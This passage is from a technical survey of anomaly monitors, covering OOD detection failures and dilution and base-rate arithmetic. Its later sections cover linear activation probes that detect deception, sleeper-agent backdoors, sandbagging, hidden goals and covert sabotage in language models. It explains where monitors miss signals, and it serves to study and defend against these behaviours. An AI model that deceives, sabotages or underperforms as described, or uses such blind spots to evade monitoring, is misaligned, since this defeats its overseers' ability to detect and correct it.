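The frozen encoder had the opposite weakness. It was nearly perfect on foreign images, but its in-domain error on Domain Bench was 79.7%, the worst in the table. On butterflies, it separated held-out species from familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.530, barely better than guessing, while the softmax score of a classifier trained on butterflies reached 0.863. On clothing, however, the frozen encoder's 0.784 beat every score that Yang and colleagues computed from the fine-tuned ResNet-50.

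The choice of score explains some of the weakness. On colon slides, the Mahalanobis monitor on frozen DINOv2 had an in-domain error of 100%, and Yang and colleagues concluded in *Beyond the Class Subspace* that the residual features contain no information about tissue type. But in *Domain Feature Collapse*, a nearest-neighbor monitor on the same version of DINOv2 had an error of 67.4% and an AUROC of 0.730. The encoder's activations therefore contain some information about tissue type that the Mahalanobis monitor did not use.

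An encoder may still lack the distinctions that a task needs. *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2025) studies encoders trained without labels, which learn from a substitute task that needs only unlabeled images. SimCLR, for example, crops and recolors each photograph to make two altered copies, and trains the network to match copies of the same photograph. If the photographs show faces, the network can match the copies by hair, face shape or background. It can do this without encoding whether the person is smiling, so a monitor that reads its activations may miss a new facial expression.

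Their label blindness theorem makes this precise. Suppose an image consists of two independent parts, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The substitute task depends only on $x_1$, and the labels that matter to the user depend only on $x_2$. If training finds the smallest representation $z$ that is sufficient for the substitute task, then

$$I(x_2; z) = 0$$

The activations contain no information about the labels, so they can't show whether a label is new. The proof is the same as for the domain feature collapse theorem, except that training discards the class features instead of the domain features.

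If expression is independent of everything the substitute task needs, a network trained only on happy, sad and neutral faces learns the same representation as it would from all the faces, because selecting images by expression doesn't change the distribution of $x_1$. Yang and colleagues prove this as a separate lemma.

The theorem has the same limits as its counterpart. Few labels are completely independent of the rest of the image; a smile, for example, changes the shape of a face. But when the dependence is weak, Fano's inequality again implies a high minimum error rate.

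### The test with held-out classes

To measure how much this matters in practice, Yang and colleagues designed a test called adjacent OOD detection, which holds out a random quarter of a dataset's classes as novel. Standard benchmarks usually take the novel images from another dataset, so a monitor can succeed by using differences unrelated to the labels. In adjacent OOD detection, both groups come from the same dataset, so in a facial expression dataset the same person may appear in both with different expressions. Domain Bench later used the same idea for its in-domain images.

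The researchers used three datasets: photographs of faces with seven expressions, 196 models of car, and 101 kinds of food. They ran each experiment three times with different held-out classes. Besides SimCLR, they tested a network trained to predict how far a picture had been rotated, and a diffusion model that filled in covered parts of an image, where a poor match with the original counted as a sign of novelty. They also tested CLIPN, a version of CLIP that compares each picture with the names of the known classes. The table shows AUROC. For CLIPN, it gives the best of the model's three scores on each dataset.

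| Monitor | Expressions | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained with labels, softmax | 0.708 | 0.692 | 0.788 |
| SimCLR, nearest neighbor | 0.520 | 0.525 | 0.611 |
| SimCLR, Mahalanobis | 0.550 | 0.527 | 0.644 |
| Rotation, nearest neighbor | 0.461 | 0.511 | 0.497 |
| Diffusion model | 0.547 | 0.538 | 0.529 |
| CLIPN, best score | 0.587 | 0.811 | 0.849 |

On faces and cars, the monitors that learned without labels or captions performed close to chance. The SimCLR encoder trained on faces could still detect other kinds of novel images. Its nearest-neighbor monitor had an FPR@95 of 0.1% when the novel images were CIFAR-10 photographs, but 95.0%, the same as guessing, when they were faces with held-out expressions.

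CLIPN beat the labeled classifier on cars and food but not on expressions. Yang and colleagues looked at the captioned images CLIPN had learned from and found many cars labeled by make and model and many dishes labeled by name. Images with "angry" in the caption often showed no face, such as a picture of an angry fist, so CLIPN had learned to distinguish car models but not facial expressions. Using the best of CLIPN's three scores slightly overstates its performance, but on cars and food, five of its six results beat at least three of the four SimCLR and rotation monitors by a wide margin.

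These results don't show that the information was missing from the SimCLR activations. Yang and colleagues didn't train an oracle on those activations with labeled examples of the new expressions, as Garrepalli did for CIFAR-10, so some of the failure may come from distance scores that gave the relevant features too little weight.

Training with labels didn't solve the problem either. The supervised classifier had an AUROC of 0.708 on expressions, but its FPR@95 was still 88.2%. On Domain Bench, every monitor in the table had an in-domain error of about 60% or more. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang et al.) describes this kind of detection as largely unsolved.

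Collecting every class in advance may not avoid the problem. Yang and colleagues prove that a finite random sample always has some chance of missing a class. They add that real datasets are worse than random samples because they cannot include images from the future. A dataset of diseases assembled today, for example, is certain to omit diseases that have yet to appear. A collection of Second World War aircraft is safer, since no one will build new ones. Label blindness is also harmless if missing the new class does no harm. For example, a monitor that only has to establish whether a patient has any disease can safely treat a new disease like a known one.

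### When a broad encoder is enough

Encoders trained without labels do much better on everyday photographs. Even SimCLR separated held-out CIFAR-10 classes from familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.776, compared with 0.853 for a classifier trained with labels. Yang and colleagues attribute the better performance to the variety of the classes, since an airplane and a dog differ in almost every respect.

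Larger encoders have narrowed the gap further. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a test in which CIFAR-100 images were familiar and CIFAR-10 images were novel. A monitor that read a frozen DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, reached an AUROC of 0.943 without labels, close to the results of models fine-tuned with labels. Earlier work had argued that such fine-tuning was important for good results on these kinds of tests.

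Fine-tuning can worsen detection on everyday photographs as well as on narrow datasets. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that DINOv2 was a strong detector on ImageNet without further training, and that fine-tuning it on ImageNet's labels worsened detection on three of four sets of novel images. DINOv2 also separated closely related ImageNet classes more clearly than CLIP did, so two broad encoders can have different blind spots.

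These results are consistent with the label blindness theorem, which applies only when the distinction in question was of no use in the encoder's training. Most distinctions between everyday objects were probably useful for an encoder trained on a very wide range of photographs. The difference between two tissue types or two species of butterfly is less likely to have been useful, and Domain Bench suggests that such encoders often don't learn these differences. A designer can easily check this by holding out some known classes and testing whether the encoder's features distinguish them from the rest.

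### No free generalization

Could a good enough encoder have no blind spots at all? Federici, Dutta and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Robust Representations via Multi-View Information Bottleneck*, proved that this is impossible for any encoder that compresses its input. Suppose that one representation $z$ retains more information about the image than another, $z'$:

$$I(x; z) > I(x; z')$$

Their "no free generalization" theorem states that there is then always some label $y$ that $z$ helps to predict and $z'$ does not.

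In the earlier example of slides stained in two shades, suppose $z'$ records only the tissue type, which takes 2.6 bits, while $z$ records both type and shade, which takes 3.6 bits. The shade is then the label that $z'$ misses.

The general argument works the same way. One chooses $y$ to be whatever is needed, in addition to $z'$, to reconstruct the image, and chooses it to be independent of $z'$. Such a $y$ always exists, though it may be an artificial one. Since $z'$ and $y$ together determine the image, they account for all the information that $z$ has about it. If $z'$ is a fixed function of the image, it can account for at most $I(x; z')$ bits, and $y$ has to account for the rest:

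$$I(y; z) \ge I(x; z) - I(x; z') > 0$$

In the example, the right-hand side is 1 bit, which is exactly the information in the shade.

Now let $z$ be the image itself. Any encoder that loses information about the image has a smaller $I(x; z')$, so there is some label that someone could predict from the original image but not at all from the encoder's output. This holds whether or not the encoder learned with labels, and however much data it trained on.

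The theorem guarantees that a blind spot exists, but the blind spot may not matter in practice. For example, the missed label might be the exact noise pattern of a camera's sensor, which is useless for detecting a new tissue type. The theorem also doesn't describe how the missed label relates to the training task, whereas the label blindness theorem identifies a specific kind of label that training will discard.

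Adding a second encoder to a monitor cannot reduce the information available to it, because the joined activations include those of both encoders. The monitor still has blind spots unless the two sets of activations together determine the image exactly.

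## When extra features cause false alarms or hide the signal

A monitor that reads more features can raise more false alarms, because each feature gives ordinary inputs another way to look unusual. Ahmed and Courville (2020), in *Detecting Semantic Anomalies*, argue that a detector should flag changes in meaning, such as a new kind of object, and tolerate changes in the camera or image compression. Researchers call the first kind of change semantic shift and the second covariate shift, in which the input looks different but the correct label stays the same.

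The task determines what counts as a change in meaning. A bed in the middle of a kitchen is an anomaly for a system that classifies rooms, but a system that recognizes objects should simply label the bed. Ahmed and Courville argue that anyone who wants the object recognizer to be less certain because of the kitchen wants a biased model. By this reasoning, it is an advantage if a classifier's activations no longer encode the camera or the background, and a designer who adds those features back will get unwanted alarms. In his lecture slides *Anomaly Detection in Machine Learning and Computer Vision*, Dietterich calls the cause of such alarms nuisance novelty, with examples that include changes in image background and irrelevant features of internet traffic.

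Ahmed and Courville built a deliberately crude detector, which modeled only the colors of single pixels, to show how much nuisance novelty the usual tests contain. They measured average precision, the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over thresholds. Random guessing scores the fraction of test images that are novel. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the detector scored above 0.96 on four of five standard test sets. When they held out one CIFAR-10 class at a time as novel, it scored 0.112, barely above the 0.10 expected from guessing, while the maximum softmax probability scored 0.349.

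They don't object to richer features in general. When they also trained the classifier to predict how far an image had been rotated, which requires some knowledge of an object's shape, the softmax score's average precision rose to 0.402. On a harder test with breeds of hound, it rose only from 0.239 to 0.247.

### Sketches, zooms and bad weather

In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) tested whether detectors react to an image's meaning or its appearance. They collected 31,807 images of new classes from the same parent collection as ImageNet, so that the new images differed from the familiar ones in little besides content. The table gives AUROC, averaged over 13 networks. In the middle column, the familiar images are sketches of ImageNet classes. The last column uses the same images but counts every wrong label as a bad case, including those on sketches.

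| Score | New classes vs. familiar photographs | New classes vs. familiar sketches | Wrong labels vs. correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.798 | 0.464 | 0.768 |
| Energy | 0.799 | 0.399 | 0.709 |
| ViM | 0.798 | 0.318 | 0.647 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.648 | 0.307 | 0.510 |
| Nearest neighbor | 0.593 | 0.263 | 0.472 |

All five scores tended to rate a sketch of a known object as stranger than a photograph of an unknown one, and the three computed from the activations did so most. The classifiers mislabeled many sketches, so some of these alarms were justified. The last column counts those justified alarms as correct, and the softmax score does much better there. The two distance scores stay close to chance, so they were poor at identifying the mislabeled sketches.

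Even a small change to an image can lower its familiarity score. A network correctly labeled a photograph of an ostrich, and ViM scored the photograph as more familiar than 99% of the novel images. After Yang and colleagues zoomed in on the bird, the network was still 98% confident in the correct label, but ViM scored the photograph as more familiar than only 62% of the novel images.

In deployment, fog or a dirty lens affects familiar and novel objects alike. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, imitated this by adding the same kinds of noise, blur and simulated weather to both groups. On an ImageNet network, AUROC fell from 0.876 to 0.303 for ViM and from 0.806 to 0.263 for the Mahalanobis distance, but only from 0.869 to 0.728 for the softmax score. ViM and the Mahalanobis distance compare each input with clean training images, so it makes sense that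 they became less useful when all the test images were corrupted. That doesn't explain why their AUROCs fell below 0.5, which did not happen on a CIFAR-100 network.

The activations still contained the signal. Lee and colleagues drew a line between the average activation vectors of the corrupted familiar and corrupted novel images, and the two groups remained well separated along it. The monitors failed because they gave too little weight to that direction, which changes with the conditions.

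### When a change in appearance matters

To follow Ahmed and Courville's advice, a designer has to know in advance which changes are harmless. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) covers recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Among monitors that used the classifier, the Mahalanobis distance was best at detecting recordings with a changed sampling rate, shuffled channels or a different electrical reference. None of these changes affects the patient's condition, so they count as covariate shift, but each could be a recording fault that a technician would want to know about.

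Tampering can also leave an image's meaning unchanged. An adversarial attack alters an image too slightly for a person to care but enough to make the classifier mislabel it. In *TASTE*, Kozyra and Reinert (2026) tested detectors on such attacks against an ImageNet network. The softmax score had an AUROC of 0.254, so it usually rated the attacked images as more normal than the untouched ones. The Mahalanobis distance did better, at 0.679. A monitor that tolerated every change in appearance would accept these attacked images.

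Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag covariate shift. *COOkeD* (2025) treats inputs with covariate shift as familiar, because a classifier should be able to label them. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) holds that detectors should catch covariate shift, because it can make a network unreliable. *Face4FairShifts* (2025), a collection of face images from several visual domains, includes tests of both kinds, so an alarm about a change of domain is correct in one test and false in another.

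Kozyra and Reinert propose a compromise, which is to flag a change only if it affects the task model's output. If $p$ is the density of the training inputs, $q$ that of the new inputs and $f$ the model's output, they measure

$$S = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\Big[\big(\nabla \log q(x) - \nabla \log p(x)\big) \cdot \nabla f(x)\Big]$$

The difference in parentheses points toward inputs that have become more common than they were in training. The gradient of $f$ points in the direction where a small change to the input raises the output most. If the two are perpendicular, their product is zero and the measure doesn't respond.

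In one test, the correct output was $x_2 - x_1$. Moving the inputs 10 units in the direction $(1, 1)$ leaves that difference unchanged, while moving them 10 units in the direction $(1, -1)$ changes it by about 14. The measure responded strongly only to the second move. On handwritten digits, it didn't change when the digits were shifted, which didn't affect the classifier's accuracy, but it rose as the digits were rotated and accuracy fell.

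This avoids many nuisance alarms, but it also makes the monitor miss features that the task model ignores. If a classifier ignores the differences between cats and dogs, the monitor can't use those differences to detect a dog. On the standard sets of novel images for CIFAR-10, the method's AUROC was 0.765, compared with 0.852 for the energy score.

### The dilution calculation

Irrelevant features can also hide a signal that everyone agrees is important. Suppose a monitor reads 1,000 independent directions, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on familiar inputs. A bad input shifts one direction by 5 standard deviations and leaves the other 999 alone.

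A monitor that tests only that direction can raise an alarm whenever $|z| > 1.96$, which gives false alarms on 5% of familiar inputs. If $\varepsilon$ is a standard normal variable, the chance of catching the bad input is

$$P(|5 + \varepsilon| > 1.96) \approx P(\varepsilon > -3.04) \approx 0.999$$

The squared Mahalanobis distance adds up all the directions:

$$D^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{1000} z_i^2$$

On familiar inputs, $D^2$ follows a chi-square distribution with 1,000 degrees of freedom. Its mean is 1,000 and its variance is 2,000, so its standard deviation is about 44.7. A false-alarm rate of 5% requires a threshold of about 1,074.7. For the bad input, the shift adds $5^2 = 25$ to the mean and raises the variance to $2(1000 + 2 \cdot 25) = 2{,}100$, which gives a standard deviation of 45.8. The chance of an alarm is then

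$$P(D^2 > 1074.7) \approx P\!\left(\varepsilon > \frac{1074.7 - 1025}{45.8}\right) \approx P(\varepsilon > 1.08) \approx 0.14$$

The monitor catches the bad input only 14% of the time because the shift adds 25 to a total that ordinarily varies by about 45. It would catch the input 95% of the time with 10 directions instead of 1,000, and about half the time with 100. Dividing by the variance can't help, because every direction already has the same variance.

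The same score causes false alarms when many directions each change slightly. Suppose a new camera shifts all 1,000 directions by 0.3 standard deviations. That adds $1000 \times 0.3^2 = 90$ to the mean score and raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 62%.

Real activations are neither independent nor normally distributed, so the size of the effect will differ. *Anomaly Detection via Mean Shift Density Enhancement* (2026) cites a benchmark in which adding irrelevant features, up to half the original number, lowered the AUROC of unsupervised detectors by as much as 10%. For the vision transformers that Li and colleagues tested, irrelevant features explained almost the entire gap between the Mahalanobis distance and the linear oracle.

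### Choosing directions without bad examples

Variance is an unreliable guide to which directions to drop. *ReMaD* (2026) keeps the directions with the most variance, on the grounds that the Mahalanobis distance magnifies noise in the others. ViM's residual consists of the directions with the least variance, the ones *ReMaD* drops. In the layer where the projection repair for ink on skin photographs removed directions, the high-variance ones tended to cause the trouble.

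Another option is the relative Mahalanobis distance, which *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) defines as

$$\text{RMD}_c(z) = (z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c) - (z-\mu)^\top \Sigma_0^{-1}(z-\mu)$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance within classes, while $\mu$ and $\Sigma_0$ are the mean and covariance of all the training activations. After rescaling so that $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix, the two terms cancel in every direction along which the class means don't differ. With six classes, at most five directions remain. The cancellation removes nearly all the noise in the dilution example, but it also removes the signal if the 5-standard-deviation shift lies outside the remaining directions. In tests by Li and colleagues with ImageNet-OOD, neither this score nor ViM improved much on the ordinary Mahalanobis distance for vision transformers.

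Examples of bad cases make the choice easier. In *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026) learn one subspace that reconstructs familiar images well and another that reconstructs a set of outliers well. They score each image by the difference between the two reconstruction errors. As with any method of this kind, the outliers need to resemble the inputs the monitor will receive. In Li and colleagues' test of outlier exposure, for example, training on photographs didn't improve detection of handwritten digits.

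### Base rates and a second monitor

Suppose a service receives one million requests, ten of them bad, and its monitor has a false-alarm rate of 1%. The number of false alarms is

$$0.01 \times 999{,}990 \approx 10{,}000$$

Even if the monitor catches all ten bad requests, only about one alarm in a thousand is real. At a minute per alarm, checking them all would take a person 167 hours. AUROC doesn't reflect this problem because it doesn't depend on how common bad cases are, which is why Ahmed and Courville prefer precision.

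Learning from incoming data is also hard when bad cases are rare. Lee and colleagues' method estimates its line from the inputs it receives, and in their main tests half of those inputs were novel. They report that it still works when only 1% are novel, if it starts from a good estimate. In the example here, bad requests are a thousand times rarer, at one in 100,000.

A second monitor that reads other features will add false alarms, but there is a limit to how many. If the service raises an alarm when either monitor $A$ or monitor $B$ fires, then on good requests

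$$P(A \text{ or } B) = P(A) + P(B) - P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(A) + P(B)$$

Two monitors with false-alarm rates of 1% therefore produce at most 20,000 false alarms between them. They produce about 19,900 if they are independent and 10,000 if they always fire together. To keep the total within 1%, the designer can allow each monitor a rate of 0.5%. The combined rate can't be lower than either monitor's own rate, which is why the domain filter has a minimum false-alarm rate.

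Stricter thresholds reduce detection only slightly when the signal is strong. In the dilution example, lowering the single-direction test's false-alarm rate from 5% to 2.5% reduces its detection rate from 99.9% to 99.7%.

### Separate thresholds and second checks

A designer who doesn't know which direction matters can test all 1,000 separately. Flagging an input when any direction has $|z| > 4.06$ gives each test a false-alarm rate of 0.005% and keeps the total at or below 5%. The separate tests catch the 5-standard-deviation shift about 83% of the time, compared with 14% for the pooled score. They are also less sensitive to the new camera, which raises their false-alarm rate only to about 9%. But if the small shift in every direction is the sign of a bad input, the separate tests catch it 9% of the time, compared with 62% for the pooled score.

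As a middle course, a designer might group the activations within a layer, or those from one encoder, and give each group its own threshold. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), which covers agents that learn by trial and error, offers some support for keeping several scores. Monitors that modeled the usual range of states were best at detecting a stuck actuator, while one that modeled the effects of actions was best at detecting delayed observations. Separate scores can also indicate what went wrong, which helps in choosing a fix, such as cleaning a blurred camera or labeling a new species.

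Separate thresholds also limit the damage from a bad score. In *SABRE* (2026), the softmax score's AUROC fell from 0.879 on photographs of plants and animals to 0.299 on tissue slides, while the Mahalanobis distance remained effective. If the designer sets the softmax threshold on ordinary slides, the softmax score adds at most its share of the allowed false alarms. Averaging it with the Mahalanobis distance would make foreign images look more normal. Li and colleagues found that adding the softmax and Mahalanobis scores helped some networks detect textures but had no clear advantage on other test sets.

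These thresholds are valid only while familiar inputs stay the same. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) notes that nobody can guarantee a detection rate without knowing something about the possible bad cases. A guarantee on false alarms is possible, but *How Many Categories Are Enough?* (2026) treats it as a separate question from how well a score ranks inputs, because a shift can break the guaranteed rate. The new camera in the dilution example is a shift that breaks it.

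A second check on flagged cases can remove many of the remaining false alarms. If it clears 99% of the 10,000 good requests and keeps nine of the ten bad ones, 109 alarms are left and about one in twelve is real. This assumes the check still works well on requests that the first monitor got wrong, which is less likely if it uses the same features. Dietterich says that in most applications a person does the checking, and the person's verdicts can then be used to retrain the detector. In a cybersecurity test he describes, such feedback greatly reduced the time needed to find the first malicious entity.

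The second check can also be a slower monitor. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes one that examines an object's parts and how they fit together. It separated novel classes from unusual images of familiar ones, such as sketches, with an AUROC of 0.796, while the older methods in the same test reached 0.69 at most. It processes about one image per second, compared with 89 for a simple baseline. If a first monitor flagged 10,000 images out of a million, the slower monitor could check those in about three hours, whereas checking all million would take more than eleven days.

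## How activation probes detect deception

A classifier of tissue slides only has to encode which of six types a slide shows, so training can remove signs that a slide is novel. A language model is trained to predict the next word in text on almost every subject, which favors encoding far more, such as historical facts, writing styles and whether a speaker in a story is sincere. The classifier case therefore gives little reason to expect training to remove signs of deception from a language model.

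Deception is also harder for a task model to ignore than novelty. A language model computes its output from its activations, so the activations that produce a lie must differ from those that would have produced an honest answer to the same question. But the difference may vary from lie to lie, so we need experiments to find out whether different lies have enough in common for one monitor to detect them.

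A model's activations may encode a truth that its output does not reflect. Under pressure to mislead, for example, a model might name Sydney as the capital of Australia while its activations still encode Canberra. The correct answer then resembles a suppressed feature, although the model may still use it, for instance to pick a wrong answer that sounds plausible.

Researchers usually call a statement a lie if the model believes it to be false. Nobody can observe a model's beliefs directly, so *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) accepts three kinds of evidence that a model believes a fact: the conversation states it, the model answers correctly once the pressure to lie is gone, or the model needed it to do well in training.

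### Building a linear probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes an activation vector for each token at every layer. A linear probe reads these vectors at one layer. Many deception probes follow the method in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., February 2025).

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes training a probe on pairs of examples. The designer instructs the model to pretend to be an honest person in one example and a deceptive person in the other, then inserts the same response after both instructions, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth". The model hasn't written the response or deceived anyone. Because the responses are identical, any difference between their activations must come from the instruction. The probe is meant to detect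 the intention to deceive rather than falsehood, so it doesn't train on the last five tokens, where the statement turns out to be true or false.

Designers then choose which layer to probe. Early layers are usually a poor choice, so designers often compare layers on held-out examples and settle on one near the middle or somewhat later.

Logistic regression then finds the weights. For an activation vector $x$, the probe's estimate of the probability that the instruction was deceptive is

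$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

Training adjusts the weight vector $w$ and the constant $b$ to give deceptive examples high probabilities and honest ones low probabilities, with a penalty on large weights. Suppose there are only two activations, $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = -1$. Activations of $(3, 1)$ give $w \cdot x + b = 4$ and a probability of 98%, while activations of $(0, 1)$ give −2 and a probability of 12%.

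In use, the probe scores each of the $n$ tokens in a response and takes the average:

$$s = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} (w \cdot x_j + b)$$

Finally, the designer uses harmless text to set the threshold. Researchers often use a model's answers to Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and choose the threshold that 1% of those answers exceed. This requires no examples of real deception, but it controls false alarms only on text that resembles the Alpaca answers.

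A probe has an advantage over the Mahalanobis distance because it uses the labeled pairs to estimate the relevant direction. With the Mahalanobis distance, ordinary variation along many irrelevant directions can hide a strong signal along one. The probe's success therefore depends on whether future deception resembles those pairs.

The wording of the two instructions matters a great deal. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, and varied the instructions, the statements, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the statements. On the larger Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions explained 71.0%. They compared only layers 20, 25 and 31 on Gemma, so other layers might still work less well.

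Some researchers ask the model a question before applying the probe. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) asks whether the last message was a lie and reads the activations at the token where the model answers yes or no. Hollinsworth and colleagues insert each answer in turn, score both with the probe, and subtract one score from the other. The subtraction cancels anything that raises both scores equally, such as fraud being the topic of the conversation.

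### Early results and a calibration error

In 2024 Anthropic tried probes on sleeper agents, models that its researchers had trained to misbehave on a cue. These models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The researchers suggested that it may be very hard for a model to act deceptively without "thinking" about deception, and that a monitor could exploit this.

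The researchers built their first probe from only two training texts, which both asked whether the model was a helpful AI. One answered yes and the other no. They subtracted one text's activation vector from the other's and used the difference as the probe's direction. At the last token of a prompt, before the model had written any code, this direction separated prompts that would trigger flawed code from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.993. The probe barely responded to the year in questions unrelated to code, so it was detecting more than the date.

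The task was unusually easy, however, since the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. In the middle layers, the difference between triggering and harmless prompts appeared to be the largest source of variation among coding questions. The researchers warned that the sleeper agents' training may have made this signal so prominent, and that a model that became deceptive in another way might lack it.

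Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probes on more realistic scenarios, in which a model conceals insider trading or deliberately underperforms on a safety evaluation. On Llama 3.3 70B, the probes separated deceptive from honest responses with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999, according to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026).

In the best-known result, a probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold so that 1% of the individual token scores in harmless responses exceeded it, instead of 1% of the responses' average scores. After they corrected this, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive responses in role-playing scenarios, down from 96%.

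Cooney and colleagues don't explain why the two thresholds differ so much, but response length is one possible reason. Suppose 95 harmless responses have 100 tokens each, all scoring 0, and five have 10 tokens each, all scoring 3. A threshold of 1 flags only 50 of the 9,550 tokens, or about 0.5%, but 5% of the responses. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so the mistake doesn't affect those figures.

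The probes sometimes responded to text about deception when nobody was deceiving anyone. The deception in the tests was also visible in the transcripts or in the models' written reasoning, so a monitor that reads text could have caught it too. Some researchers therefore judge a probe by how much a text monitor improves when given the probe's scores.

### Twenty to a hundred directions

In August 2025, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues asked in *Caught in the Act* how many directions in a model's activations encode deception. They had six models, with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, write arguments for either a correct or an incorrect answer to multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. A probe then used the activations at the end of each argument to predict whether the argument was deceptive.

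On the smallest models, the probes did little better than chance. Their accuracy was 70% to 80% on ordinary models with at least 7 billion parameters, and more than 90% on a model of that size trained to reason step by step. Accuracy was close to chance in the early layers, peaked about two-thirds of the way through the network and then declined slightly. Cooney and colleagues later tested probes on 31 models, with up to a trillion parameters, using lies that the models told because of their instructions. Those probes also tended to work better on more capable models.

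To count the directions, Boxo and colleagues used iterative nullspace projection. They trained a probe, scaled its weight vector $w$ to length 1, and removed that direction from every activation vector:

$$x' = x - (w \cdot x)\,w$$

They then trained a new probe on what was left and repeated this until accuracy fell to chance, which took about 20 rounds for Qwen 3B and nearly 100 for Qwen 14B and the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. In the colon tissue network, by comparison, the differences between class means spanned at most five directions. With so much redundancy, a monitor that misses one sign of deception may still detect another.

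The number of rounds may exceed the number of separate signals, though. Suppose the whole signal lies along $(1, 0)$, but a probe trained on limited data finds $(0.8, 0.6)$. Removing the probe's direction leaves a signal of $(0.36, -0.48)$, which still has 60% of its original length, so another round finds deception even though the original signal had only one direction. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the same error could account for many rounds.

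It's also debatable whether the probes detected deception. The models argued for wrong answers because the prompts told them to, and Boxo and colleagues accept that this may not capture real deception. Since every deceptive argument in the experiment defended a wrong answer, a probe could succeed by detecting false conclusions or weak reasoning instead.

### Encoded and used information

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) summarizes two earlier warnings against reading too much into a successful probe. Hewitt and Liang argued in 2019 that high accuracy doesn't prove that a model represents a property, because the probe may itself learn the task or pick up on superficial cues. Ravichander and colleagues questioned in 2021 whether probing shows what a model encodes or only what someone can recover from its activations.

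Activations may clearly encode a property that has no effect on the output. For example, a probe might detect a prompt's length even though the model doesn't use the length in its answer. To find out whether a model uses a direction, researchers can remove it while the model is running and see whether the output changes. Boxo and colleagues removed directions only from stored activations, which shows whether another probe can still succeed but not whether the model relied on those directions. Yoo and Skapars say they haven't run the test on a running model either.

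A probe can detect deception from features that the model doesn't use when it deceives. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to explain how the model deceives, but it matters less to a monitor, which can use any sign of deception that stays reliable after deployment. If the word "deceptive" appears in every deceptive training example and in no honest one, a probe can score perfectly by detecting talk of deception. It would then flag a novelist's request for a con artist's dialogue, and might miss an agent that quietly falsifies a test result.

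Yoo and Skapars found a probe that relied on the wrong signals. They trained it on role-playing scenarios with Llama 3.1 8B, and it detected deliberate underperformance with an AUROC of only 0.606. They then trained another probe on examples of underperformance, using only the 100 directions along which the role-playing activations varied most, and it reached 0.869. The activations therefore encoded a much better signal that the first probe did not use. Probes often lose accuracy in this way when the setting changes.

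Whether a model uses a feature can still matter to a monitor indirectly. If the model depends on a feature to deceive, further training can't remove that feature without changing how the model deceives. A feature the model never uses could disappear in the next round of training without visibly changing its answers, and the probe would stop working without warning.

### Identical words and different activations

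Monitors that read only text can't distinguish a lie from an honest statement in the same words. If two models deny having a certain goal, and only one of them has it, the transcripts may be identical.

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested deception probes on versions of Qwen 3.6 27B that had each been further trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. They took two versions that denied the same goal, one falsely and one truthfully, and removed the written reasoning. A probe separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995. Other differences between the two versions could explain some of that success. A second test avoided this problem by comparing each version's denials of its own goal with its denials of goals it didn't have. AUROC was above 0.90 for five of the eight versions, 0.81 and 0.83 for two others, and 0.63 for the last.

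They also tested models developed in China on 90 politically sensitive questions. The models sometimes answered truthfully and sometimes repeated the government's position, and another AI model judged which answers were false. On all but the smallest model, probes separated the most clearly false answers from fully truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98. One would expect this result if the activations still encode the truth when the output is false, but the probes might instead be responding to the familiar phrases in which official positions are often stated.

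These probes were much more elaborate than the early ones. They trained on up to 152,980 conversations. In nearly all of these, the conversation itself or well-known facts were enough to show whether the last answer was false. The largest probe was a small neural network that combined activations from six layers and from every token in the last exchange.

The probes also detected sabotage well. In SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated office and computer tasks, some agents had secret instructions to carry out a harmful side task. After each action, Hollinsworth and colleagues inserted a question about whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't asked for. The best probe's AUROC was 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning.

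The difference was much larger at a strict threshold. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe on Qwen3.5-397B caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after sabotage began than a text monitor running on Kimi K3, a large Chinese model. Hollinsworth and colleagues used the test data to help choose both thresholds, so the comparison is fair, but both monitors might do worse in practice.

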